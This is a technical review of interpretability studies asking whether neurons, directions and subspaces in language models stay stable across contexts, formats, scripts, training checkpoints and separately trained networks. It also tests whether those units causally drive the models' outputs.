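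The two uses of "for" share five times as many neurons as expected by chance, but only about twice as many as a typical pair of constructs. The design probably lowers this overlap somewhat. When constructs share a keyword, roughly a fifth of the B prompts use that keyword in the other construct's role, so the subtraction penalises the neurons that respond to "for" in both roles.

A linear probe would not have revealed any of this, because probes on the trained model separated A from B with a median accuracy of 0.999 and did just as well at separating loops from comprehensions. Even in the untrained network, probes on the neurons separated A from B with a median accuracy of 0.80, which shows how much of the distinction is already available from the text.

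### Removing the neurons

Wilam tested whether the model uses the selected neurons by setting them to zero and measuring how well the model predicted tokens that the construct determines, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Only 16 constructs had suitable positions. Removing a construct's top-5% set raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70), which makes the probability of the correct token about a third lower than with the random set. The largest effect was 5.95 nats, for `try`, or a factor of about 380 in probability.

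Removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing the average random set for 14 of the 16 constructs. For 8 constructs, it did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for many of the constructs, but it doesn't show that they matter *specifically* for them. The top-5% set for the for loop contains a disproportionate number of neurons that are also in many other sets, and removing these could harm predictions throughout the code. A stricter control would remove the neurons selected for `import` and measure the effect on loops.

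### Larger models and Rust

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) applied the intersection method again, this time to two larger models whose weights are mostly nonzero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. He used 58 constructs from Python and 57 from Rust, a language with stricter syntax.

The problem of neurons that are always active seems worse here. In Qwen's late layers, the intersections grew to include nearly the whole layer. The consistency filter had no effect, because every neuron that passed the activation threshold on one variation passed it on all of them. Wilam takes this as a sign of stable concept detectors, but neurons that respond to any code would behave the same way. The result is also surprising, because some neurons should have activations close to the threshold and pass it on only some variations.

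The subtraction still gave broadly similar results in the two models, whose rankings of the constructs by concept fraction had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Some of this agreement may come from the snippets, because both models would be affected if one construct's checkers were less like its normal use than another's. In Python, syntax had a higher concept fraction than builtins in both models. Simple statements averaged a higher concept fraction than other syntax in Qwen (31% compared with 9%) but not in DeepSeek (14% compared with 15%).

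Wilam then compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs across the two languages, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`, which both define functions. He counted a pair as shared if at least 10% of the smaller set was also in the other. All seven pairs met this threshold in DeepSeek, and six did in Qwen. The overlap for iteration, including loops, was 53% in DeepSeek and 34% in Qwen.

The 10% threshold is probably too low. In one layer of Qwen, random groups of Rust constructs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.112. For sets of equal size, that means unrelated constructs share about 20% of their neurons. Three of Qwen's six successful pairs were below that level, although the two measures are not exactly comparable. The high share for iteration is more convincing.

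The follow-up also included an ablation with a better test of specificity. Wilam removed the neurons left after subtraction and measured the change in the log probability of a target token, first on snippets with the construct and then on checker snippets. The difference between the two changes is negative if the removal hurts the construct more than the bare keyword. He did this only for Python in Qwen, and reported the layer where each construct had the largest effect:

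| Construct | Neurons removed | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| `def` | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

He counts the first four as successes, `def` and `for` as marginal, and `break` as a failure. Even the successes are small, and the effect for `import` corresponds to a change of about 5% in the token's probability. Random neurons moved the result by 0.066 for `try` and by the same amount in the opposite direction for `break`, more than any selected set did. With that much variation, the four successes are only weak evidence that the neurons are specific to their constructs.

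Sets of fewer than about 20 neurons had no measurable effect, but probes could distinguish the constructs from the checker snippets with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer. Neurons that the threshold leaves out must therefore also contain this information, as we would expect if the model spreads a construct over many small activations.

### How the population changes the answer

Because Wilam recorded every property of every prompt, he could give the contexts different proportions without running the model again. He measured the resulting shift using the distance between two profiles,

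d = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is their cosine similarity. The distance between two draws of the same population is one noise unit. At the median similarity of 0.986, it is √(2 × 0.014), or about 0.17. The median shift of 2.34 under new proportions is in these units, and it left a median similarity to the original of 0.91. Only 4 of the 188 constructs stayed within one unit. Two of these had already failed the check that the keyword is the same token in A and B, which leaves just `global` and `continue`.

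Wilam designed the new proportions, so the shift does not show how far a profile would move between two real codebases. He also reported the shift for whole profiles but not for the top-5% sets. The same recordings could be used to count the neurons that stay in the top-5% set under every mixture. That count would directly estimate the invariant core for that range of contexts.

The result of a comparison also depends on the contrast prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed in Gemma-2-2B and changed only the contrast prompts. In one of its two tasks, replacing them with unrelated web text reduced the Jaccard overlap between the selected connections to 0.07, although the resulting steering vectors still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. In the other task, sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely when the contrast prompts lacked the multiple-choice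 format. The target and contrast prompts then differed in both sycophancy and format, so the comparison could not isolate sycophancy.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts for the same grammatical task fell into two groups of templates, with almost no overlap between the connections that mattered for each. Training models to be sparse did not remove this dependence on the template.

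Controlled inputs can show whether a neuron depends on a construct or only on its keyword, because valid Python contains the keyword both with and without the construct, and a parser can tell the two cases apart. They can also show whether the result holds in other contexts, if the prompt population includes them. But no set of valid Python prompts can separate a for loop from its colon, because every for loop has one. Rust's for loops use braces instead, so a neuron selected in both languages cannot depend on the colon, though it could still depend on the word "for".

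## Do the units that ignore wording and format also drive the model's answers?

A unit that represents a concept should keep nearly the same activation when the wording or format changes but the concept doesn't, and its activation should change when the concept does. Stability tests mostly check the first requirement, so a neuron that outputs the same value on every input passes them all. The neurons that are active on almost any Python code behave almost like this constant neuron.

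Researchers can check both requirements at once by comparing how much a unit responds in each case:

selectivity = response to changes of meaning / response to changes of wording.

A unit that tracks only the meaning has a very high ratio. For the neuron that always outputs 3, the ratio is 0/0.

Even a highly selective unit might have no effect on what the model writes. In some recent experiments, the units that best ignored script or format had less influence on the output than units tied to one script or format.

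### Training on both kinds of change

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, used both requirements to train a set of directions. They started from 1,400 sentences and had a language model, Mistral-7B, write about 24 paraphrases and 21 changed versions of each, for a total of 64,093 sentences. The paraphrases vary the style, for instance by being more formal or verbose. The changed versions make edits such as swapping one thing for another, adding a negation or altering a quantity. For example, one changed version of "Describe the conservation of dolphins" asks about whales.

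For every variant, they recorded a model's activations at the last position in one layer and subtracted those of the original sentence. This gives a displacement, Δz. They then trained 256 directions, the columns of a matrix A, to minimise

‖Δz_meaning − Aα‖² + λ‖AᵀΔz_paraphrase‖² + μ‖AᵀA − I‖²,

where α has at most 32 nonzero entries. The first term requires a combination of at most 32 directions to reproduce the displacement that a change of meaning causes. The second penalises any response to a paraphrase, and the third keeps the directions nearly perpendicular. Without the first term, directions that respond to nothing would satisfy the paraphrase penalty perfectly.

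Selectivity below is the squared response to meaning changes divided by the squared response to paraphrases, measured on variants not used for training updates.

| Directions | Selectivity across seven models |
|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of change | 1.05–2.05 |
| Trained only to reproduce meaning changes | 0.58–1.02 |
| Main axes of variation in the meaning changes | 0.58–0.93 |
| Random | 0.57–0.86 |

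The response along random directions mostly reflects how far the activations move. The ratios for these directions are below 1, so paraphrasing a sentence generally moves the activations further than changing its meaning does. This makes sense because a paraphrase can rewrite the whole sentence, while a change of meaning often replaces one word.

However, directions can have a high ratio while capturing little of the change in meaning. One variant of the method let the directions change with the sentence, and selectivity rose above 40 in one model. But the reconstructed displacements had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the real ones, compared with 0.68 for the standard method.

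The standard directions are also much more selective for some changes than others. In the six models with detailed results, selectivity was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation but only 0.49 to 0.68 for swapping one entity for another. Along these directions, a paraphrase of the dolphin sentence would typically produce about 1.5 to 2 times the squared response produced by replacing dolphins with whales. Directions that capture the core of the concept "dolphin" would need to respond more to the replacement than to the paraphrase.

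Ahtesham and Zhong tested the directions on several kinds of unfamiliar text:

- When they left two of the eight paraphrase styles out of training, selectivity on those styles was between 1.13 and 3.32. It was lowest for simplified and verbose paraphrases, at 60% to 68% of its level on the training styles.
- On variants of sentences that were absent from training, it was 0.96 to 1.76.
- On 210 pairs from another collection, where paraphrases and meaning changes look more alike, it was 1.61 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.68 in Mistral-7B. Random directions scored 1.32 and 1.54.

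The advantage over random directions was therefore much smaller on the closely matched pairs. In Qwen it fell from a factor of 2.3 to 1.2, and in Mistral from 1.9 to 1.1. Much of the original advantage may have come from discounting large rewrites rather than from tracking meaning.

A retrieval test also checks both requirements, because it uses the model's activations to match a paraphrase to its original and to tell that original apart from 1,399 others. Ahtesham and Zhong found the right sentence 29% to 46% of the time with the 256 trained directions, compared with 20% to 29% with 256 main axes. But the full activations did better than the trained directions in five of the seven models.

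For the causal test, they took 500 pairs of an original and a changed sentence. They subtracted the trained directions' contribution from the changed sentence's activations, which should move the model's predictions towards those for the original. They measured this with

R = 1 − D(target, after) / D(target, before),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An R of 1 would mean that the predictions had become identical to the target. The median R was 0.07 to 0.29, depending on the model, and adding the same contribution to the original sentence gave 0.08 to 0.28. Using other trained directions at the same strength, or shuffling the weights, had almost no effect.

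The directions can influence the output, but this test doesn't show that ignoring paraphrases makes them more influential. Subtracting a good approximation of the displacement ("changed minus original") from "changed" must give something close to "original", whichever directions are used to approximate it. The directions trained only for reconstruction approximate the displacement slightly better, so they might have worked just as well. Ahtesham and Zhong did not include them in the causal test.

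### Neurons that survive a change of script or word order

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked at neurons that respond mainly to one language or a few. They measured how often each neuron is active in each language and scaled these rates to add up to 1, giving shares p_k. They then calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

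which is low when the activity is concentrated in few languages. After dropping neurons that are rarely active in every language, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

They repeated the selection after changing the text in two ways. In the first, they romanized Hindi or Russian text, writing the same words in Latin letters. In the second, they kept the original script but randomly shuffled the words within each sentence.

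Romanization replaced most of the selected neurons. The Jaccard overlap between the sets for original and romanized text was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, while shuffling left an overlap of about 0.60. The neurons selected for romanized text also had almost no overlap with those selected for English.

The model's failure to understand romanized text cannot fully explain this. Llama-3-8B translated romanized Russian into English nearly as well as Cyrillic Russian, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.75 for similarity to a reference translation. But romanization lowered its score for Hindi much more, from 0.72 to 0.42.

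The selection method may exaggerate the effect of script. Verma and colleagues applied it separately to the romanized corpus, in which every language uses Latin letters. A neuron could respond equally to Hindi in both scripts and still drop out of the lowest 1% if it also responds to romanized Urdu or Marathi.

Shuffling the words of "the dog chased the cat" hides who chased whom, so a neuron that represents who did what should not survive shuffling. But shuffled Hindi is still Hindi, so a neuron that represents the language should survive, as should one that represents Devanagari letters or common Hindi words. Shuffling can't distinguish these possibilities, but romanization removes the Devanagari and keeps the language. Most of the selected neurons dropped out under romanization, so they probably track the script more than the language.

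Removing the neurons gave a similar result. Verma and colleagues set the neurons that had survived shuffling to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the perplexity of Hindi text rose by a factor of 2.79, compared with 1.06 when random neurons were set to zero. The model also started mixing scripts within words, for example writing the name Lockwood with a Devanagari first letter and Latin letters after it. Verma and colleagues conclude that these neurons support script and spelling, not fluency, which is quite plausible for neurons that ignore word order.

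For the romanization experiment, they replaced each neuron's activation during Hindi text with its average on English, and vice versa. These are the changes in perplexity for Hindi:

| Model | Neurons selected in both scripts | Neurons selected only in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 1.05 | × 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | × 1.06 | × 7.74 |

The model often abandoned Hindi and continued in English, so the fall to 0.31 is not an improvement. In both models, then, the script-specific neurons have a large effect and the neurons that ignore script have a small one. Yet in Llama-3.2-1B, the activity of the neurons that ignore script best predicted a language's family, grammar and sound system.

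Verma and colleagues conclude that text generation depends most on neurons that are invariant to surface changes. Their word-order results generally support this, but their script results in the Llama models suggest the opposite. The script results are uncertain because there is so little overlap between scripts that the shared set probably contains few neurons, which would limit its effect. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the Hindi neurons that are invariant to script raised perplexity by a factor of 2.23, compared with 1.04 for random neurons, so these neurons do seem to matter in that model.

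### Format-agnostic neurons

Changes in script and word order are fairly superficial. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed the same reasoning in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They used 18 concepts, such as greatest common divisors and the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", with three examples of each concept in each of the six formats, giving 324 inputs.

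They also used entropy, but looked for neurons where it is high. Here p_k is the share of a neuron's average absolute activation that falls in format k. Entropy reaches its maximum, log 6, when the neuron is equally active in all six formats. In each of five models, the proportion of "format-agnostic" neurons peaked in the middle layers, at 20% to 23%.

That figure depends on a relative cutoff, the 90th percentile of entropy. If the percentile is calculated over all the neurons in a model, a tenth of them must pass, so the middle layers have about twice their share. This does not show that a fifth of their neurons ignore format in any absolute sense. The measure also does not take the concept into account, so the neuron that always outputs 3 would have the maximum entropy. It therefore tests only one of the two requirements, that a neuron ignore format.

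Yuan and Su also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the concept in one format and tested them on another. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 33% in GPT-2 XL to 60% in Mistral-7B, compared with 5.6% (one in 18) for guessing. But the probes used the whole layer, so the result doesn't show that the format-agnostic neurons carry the concept. Some of the accuracy may also come from details shared across formats, because the same three examples appear in each one. For instance, a probe might rely on the numbers in a problem about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

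To isolate the concept, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept over all formats and found the ten directions along which these averages differ most. They then copied only this part of the activations from one format to another, a technique known as activation patching:

h′ = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target),

where the rows of B are the ten directions. After this change, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing all the activations preserved only 44% to 56%.

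Yuan and Su interpret this as evidence that the ten directions cause the model to reason about the concept in any format. But the source and target had the same concept, so success meant the output did not change. Replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. The result shows that the concept directions are compatible between formats, but it provides little evidence of how much they affect the model's answers. A better test would be to copy them from a different concept and check whether the output changes to match it.

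The ablation results are more informative. In every model, removing five format directions changed the next-token distribution more (a KL divergence of 0.70 to 2.02) than removing the ten concept directions did (0.05 to 0.43). The inputs may partly explain this. Each one already includes its conclusion, so the model has nothing left to solve, and the next token depends mainly on whether the text is code, prose or mathematics.

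### Function vectors and concept vectors

The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the model has to produce an answer. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model can infer the task from the examples and continue with "dirty". Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry much of the information about the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the activations in another prompt can make the model perform the same task.

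Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the heads that drive the model's answers on such a task also represent its concept the same way in every format. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each appeared as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

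They selected heads in two ways. For the causal selection, they corrupted the examples so that these no longer showed the relation ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"). They then replaced the output of one head, a, with its average ā from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped:

CIE(a) = P(correct answer | corrupted prompt, a := ā) − P(correct answer | corrupted prompt).

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The heads with the highest average over all the datasets form the function vector.

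The other selection ignores the model's answers. For every pair of prompts i and j, Opiełka and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity S_ij between the head's two outputs. They set M_ij to 1 if the prompts had the same relation, whatever the format, and to 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two:

RSA(a) = ρ(S_ij, M_ij).

RSA stands for representational similarity analysis. The heads with the highest scores form what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. The score reflects both requirements, because a head scores high only if its outputs are similar for the same relation and different for different relations. But it doesn't measure invariance alone. About a third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format, so a head can raise its score somewhat by grouping antonyms within each format separately.

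The two methods chose almost entirely different heads:

| Model | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 |

In every model, the two top-five lists have no heads in common. The top-100 lists overlap three to seven times as much as they would under random selection, so the two properties are related. Both kinds of head tend to be in similar layers, which would explain some of that overlap.

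The function vectors were also strongly tied to format. Vectors for different relations in the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The pattern persisted when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they retained some information about format.

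In Llama 70B, three heads were among the ten with the largest causal effect in *every* format. Random lists of ten would almost never share a head, so these three are an invariant core under the intersection definition. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs distinguished the relations well. But for the same relation, their outputs in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, so what these heads encode changes with the format.

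In other cases, even the causal heads depend on how the prompt presents the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples, using 20 heads for each. The two sets shared seven heads in two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and four in two models with 8 billion. Both overlaps are well above chance, but most of the heads in each set are specific to instructions or to examples.

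### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested what the two vectors do when added to a model's activations. They wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. In one prompt, the first relation was antonym and the final word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

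| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, so the French function vector conveyed "French" as well as "antonym". The multiple-choice vector mostly produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector raised "sweet" every time.

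This example is clearer than most. Overall, function vectors had stronger effects when the format matched, while concept vectors had weaker effects that held up better in other formats. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts moved the model towards *Spanish* antonyms. It seems that the vectors strengthen the relation and the prompt determines the language. Truth directions showed a similar trade-off, since the general direction steered the model less effectively than the domain-specific ones.

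Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency as the KL divergence between the model's predictions after steering with vectors from two different formats. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. But this measure favours weak vectors, because a vector that has no effect leaves both predictions unchanged, which gives a divergence of 0. The "salty" example is better evidence because the concept vector had a large effect whichever format it came from.

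Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt.

The causal test could have favoured format-specific heads because it took the replacement outputs from the same format. To check this, they copied outputs between formats in Llama 70B. In all six combinations of formats, none of the five heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer was among the top five for concept vectors, while one to four were among the top five for function vectors. The evidence is good for transfers into open-ended prompts, but the rankings are less reliable for transfers into multiple-choice prompts, where no head raised that probability by more than 0.02.

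### Why would the invariant heads have so little effect?

The model may compute the relation in a format-independent way but not use it for these tasks. The invariant heads would then be a by-product, perhaps of something that is useful for other text. Steering does not rule this out, because the best results required multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15, and a model may respond to such a large push even if it doesn't use the heads' normal output. Invariance and causal influence can occur together in other tasks. Yuan and Su cite work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on subject–verb agreement, which found directions with the same causal role in English and Spanish.

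The invariant heads could also affect the answer in a way that the patching experiment misses. In one of two hypotheses that Opiełka and colleagues propose, the invariant heads detect the relation and pass it to the causal heads, which turn it into an answer in the right format. If several invariant heads have to agree before the causal heads respond, restoring one at a time would have little effect, even though the group as a whole is essential. This hypothesis requires at least some of the invariant heads to be in earlier layers than the causal heads, because heads in the same layer can't use each other's output.

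Their other hypothesis is that the invariant heads are a backup that compensates when other components fail. The patching experiment could miss a backup that contributes only when the causal heads stop working, because the causal heads still run on a corrupted prompt, although with the wrong information. Simple duplication is a less convincing explanation, because if one invariant head could do the job alone, restoring it should have raised the probability of the correct answer.

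An experiment on intact prompts could decide between these explanations. A researcher would replace the outputs of all the top invariant heads together with their average over the seven relations, keeping the format the same. This removes the information about which relation it is and leaves the information about format. The researcher would do the same to the causal heads, then to both groups, with random heads from the same layers as a control. In a final run, they would remove the information from the invariant heads while holding the causal heads' outputs at their normal values. The explanations predict different losses in accuracy:

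| Explanation | Invariant heads removed | Causal heads removed | Both removed | Invariant heads removed, causal heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | None | Large | Same as causal heads alone | None |
| Route through the causal heads | Large | Large | About the same as causal heads alone | Little or none |
| Backup | Little or none | Moderate | More than the two separate losses combined | Little or none |

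If removing the invariant heads caused a large loss even with the causal heads held fixed, the invariant heads would have to act through some other part of the model.

Replacing the relation would be even more convincing than removing it. The researcher could set the invariant heads' outputs to their averages from synonym prompts while the examples still show antonyms. If those heads control the task, the model's answer to "salty" should change from "sweet" to something like "briny", whether the synonym prompts were open-ended or multiple-choice.

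## Does the same core return when the model is trained again?

The experiments on datasets, wording and format changed the inputs but not the network, so a core that persists across them could still be an accident of one training run. Training starts from random weights, and two runs can reach the same accuracy with very different final weights. Neurons that respond to loops in every codebase may therefore be specific to one trained copy of the model. Retraining exposes such accidents, but it does little to expose a confound, because each new run learns from the same data, in which loops come with colons.

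Neuron numbers have no meaning between runs, because we can swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. The activations that pass between layers have even more freedom. We can multiply them by any invertible matrix A, as long as the rest of the network, f, first undoes the change:

f′(Ah) = f(A⁻¹Ah) = f(h).

Every output stays the same, although the coordinates and the angles between directions may all be different.

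### Later in the same run

Within one training run, a given index refers to the same neuron at every checkpoint, so researchers can intersect the sets from different checkpoints. Wilam did this for 169 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, using his calibrated profiles to select the top 5% of neurons at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training.

For the 16 constructs in his ablation test, the loss on the tokens they determine had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, but the model's dependence on the selected neurons kept growing. The extra loss from removing the current set instead of a random one rose from 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 in the finished model.

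Meanwhile, the members of the set were still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 constructs. Only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were in the final set, compared with 5% expected by chance. Removing the earlier set from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random one, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.42). Wilam also added artificial settling to his measurements to test whether his rule would detect it. The rule detected 99% of abrupt settlings but missed gradual ones that began at a trillion tokens or later.

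Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% entered it again later, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were also outside it, so the turnover is not completely random. Most departures were too large to be noise around the 5% cutoff. Wilam concludes that there is a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the set at any checkpoint is a changing sample from it. This resembles the interchangeable neurons in the hallucination experiments, except that here the sample changes because the network changes. If he is right, the pool is a better candidate for a core than any one set.

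The neuron sets for the two "for" tokens also became more similar during training. The overlap between the sets for indented and unindented loops rose from 44% of the maximum that noise allows at the first checkpoint to 59% at the end. It rose for all 12 constructs whose keyword has two such tokens, so the neurons came to depend somewhat less on the token and more on its role.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found much more persistent neurons for subject–verb agreement, the rule that gives "the key to the cabinets *is*" but "the keys to the cabinet *are*". They studied one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated effect on the verb and kept the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50%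 sufficient.

All the models learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of training, and their groups of neurons then tended to shrink. In Pythia-1B, a group of 42 neurons had shrunk to 21 by a later checkpoint. All 21 came from the original 42, and 18 of them were still in the final group. In the smaller models, the neurons present at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of the smallest group. The attention heads were less persistent, and in Pythia-1B the head that carried the subject's number to the verb changed during training.

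The two results may differ because Yao and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas Wilam selected them by how strongly they respond. A few influential neurons could remain while thousands of weaker responders are replaced. Set size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Wilam found similar turnover in the top 1%. But removing the old set did clearly less damage than removing the current one, and the damage should have been nearly equal if influential neurons had stayed in Wilam's sets. Ranking OpenCoder's neurons by their effect on the answer would help settle this.

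### A core without neuron numbers

To compare separately trained networks, Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a subspace, a set of directions and all their combinations, instead of a list of neurons. The method works on one layer:

1. Run the model on N inputs and record the activations. Subtract their mean and make them the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each input, calculate how much each output of interest would change if the activations moved slightly in any direction. Make these gradients the rows of a matrix J.
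3. Multiply the two matrices and decompose the result: HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Keep the first r columns of U, which belong to the largest values in Σ. The algorithmic core is the subspace spanned by the columns of HᵀU_r.

Each entry of HJᵀ is the product of an activation and a gradient. A direction therefore adds nothing if the activations vary a lot along it without affecting the output, or if changes along it would affect the output but the activations never vary that way.

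The extraction uses no ablations, so Schiffman can use them afterwards to test the core. Let P be the projection onto the core. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when Ph replaces the activations h, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when h − Ph replaces them.

In the simplest test, Schiffman trained three small transformers, each with a different seed, to predict the next symbol in a random sequence made up of four symbols. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle (a Markov chain, since only the current symbol matters). All three networks reached an accuracy of 0.748, where the best possible is 0.75. In each, the method found a three-dimensional core in the 64-dimensional activations. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 0.748, and removing it lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.26, about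 the same as guessing.

The three cores were nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random three-dimensional subspaces would have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, so knowing where the core lies in one network doesn't help find it in another.

The contents of the cores matched much better. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combination of coordinates in one core and the combination in the other that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on. For each pair of networks, the first two correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.927 and 0.958.

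Two of those three correlations are weak evidence because all the networks processed the same sequences. In a larger experiment with 12 seeds, even random three-dimensional subspaces had correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 on these two measures. Only the third correlation was clearly higher for the cores (0.95) than for random subspaces (0.16) and cores from untrained networks (0.45).

Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the state evolves, closely matched those of the true chain in every network (for example, 0.48 to 0.51 where the true value is 0.50). But much of this agreement follows from the task. Four symbols differ from their average along at most three dimensions, so a core that holds only the current symbol will have three dimensions in any network. The fitted matrix will then have the chain's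 eigenvalues too, even if the network only stores the symbol. Random subspaces and untrained networks did not reproduce the eigenvalues, so training did isolate the symbol, but the match is much weaker evidence that the networks share an algorithm.

### A core that grows

In another experiment, Schiffman trained three networks to add numbers modulo 53, where 50 + 5 gives 2. The networks first memorised the training examples and didn't begin to solve new ones until around epoch 800. Compact cores appeared at the same time, and in each of them the matrix for "add 1" acted as a set of rotations. Rotations suit this task because a network can represent a number as an angle and add by turning it. Any of 26 rotation speeds would work, and the three networks learned different ones, so the same kind of mechanism returned but with different rotations.

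The cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as training continued to epoch 20,000. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number Schiffman had to remove to destroy performance rose sharply. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to be the cause, because the cores stayed compact when Schiffman switched it off after epoch 900.

A penalty on weights produces a larger core because it applies to their squares. If correct answers require a total strength of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1 for one rotation with strength 1, but 26 × (1/26)², or about 0.04, for 26 rotations with strength 1/26 each. The penalty is lowest when the model uses every rotation, so the size of the core depends on when training stops, even if accuracy has been perfect for thousands of epochs.

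### One axis for singular and plural

Schiffman then extracted cores for subject–verb agreement from six published language models, using 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets". In every model, a single axis in a late layer was enough. Each score below is the chance that the model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one.

| Model | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
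|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Keeping only the axis *improved* agreement, and removing it lowered the scores to well below 0.5. This is probably because the other noun in each prompt always has the opposite number from the subject. If the axis carries the subject's number and the other noun has some influence on the remaining activations, removing the axis leaves the model producing a verb that agrees with "cabinets". The rest of the layer therefore still contains information about number.

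The prompts' positions along the axis correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons involving the other families. Any two axes that separate singular from plural would correlate to some extent on these prompts. The correlations stayed positive when Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the axes also match somewhat on finer differences between prompts.

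The choice of task largely explains why the core has just one dimension. The output was a single number, the model's total score for "are" and "were" minus its total for "is" and "was". If the path from the chosen layer to the output is linear, this number has the same gradient for every prompt. All the rows of J are then identical, HJᵀ has rank one, and the method must return one axis whatever the model has learned. The path was linear in GPT-2 Large. In the other five models it included some nonlinear steps, so more dimensions were possible, but the chosen layers were all in the last eighth of the network, where the gradients probably differ little between prompts.

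The task does not guarantee that the axis controls anything, though. Schiffman compared it with the direction the output layer uses to tell the verbs apart, which was sufficient but not necessary. Flipping the core's axis while the models wrote freely also produced errors such as "artificial intelligence have", although "has" and "have" were not used to find the axis. This is good evidence for a general representation of grammatical number.

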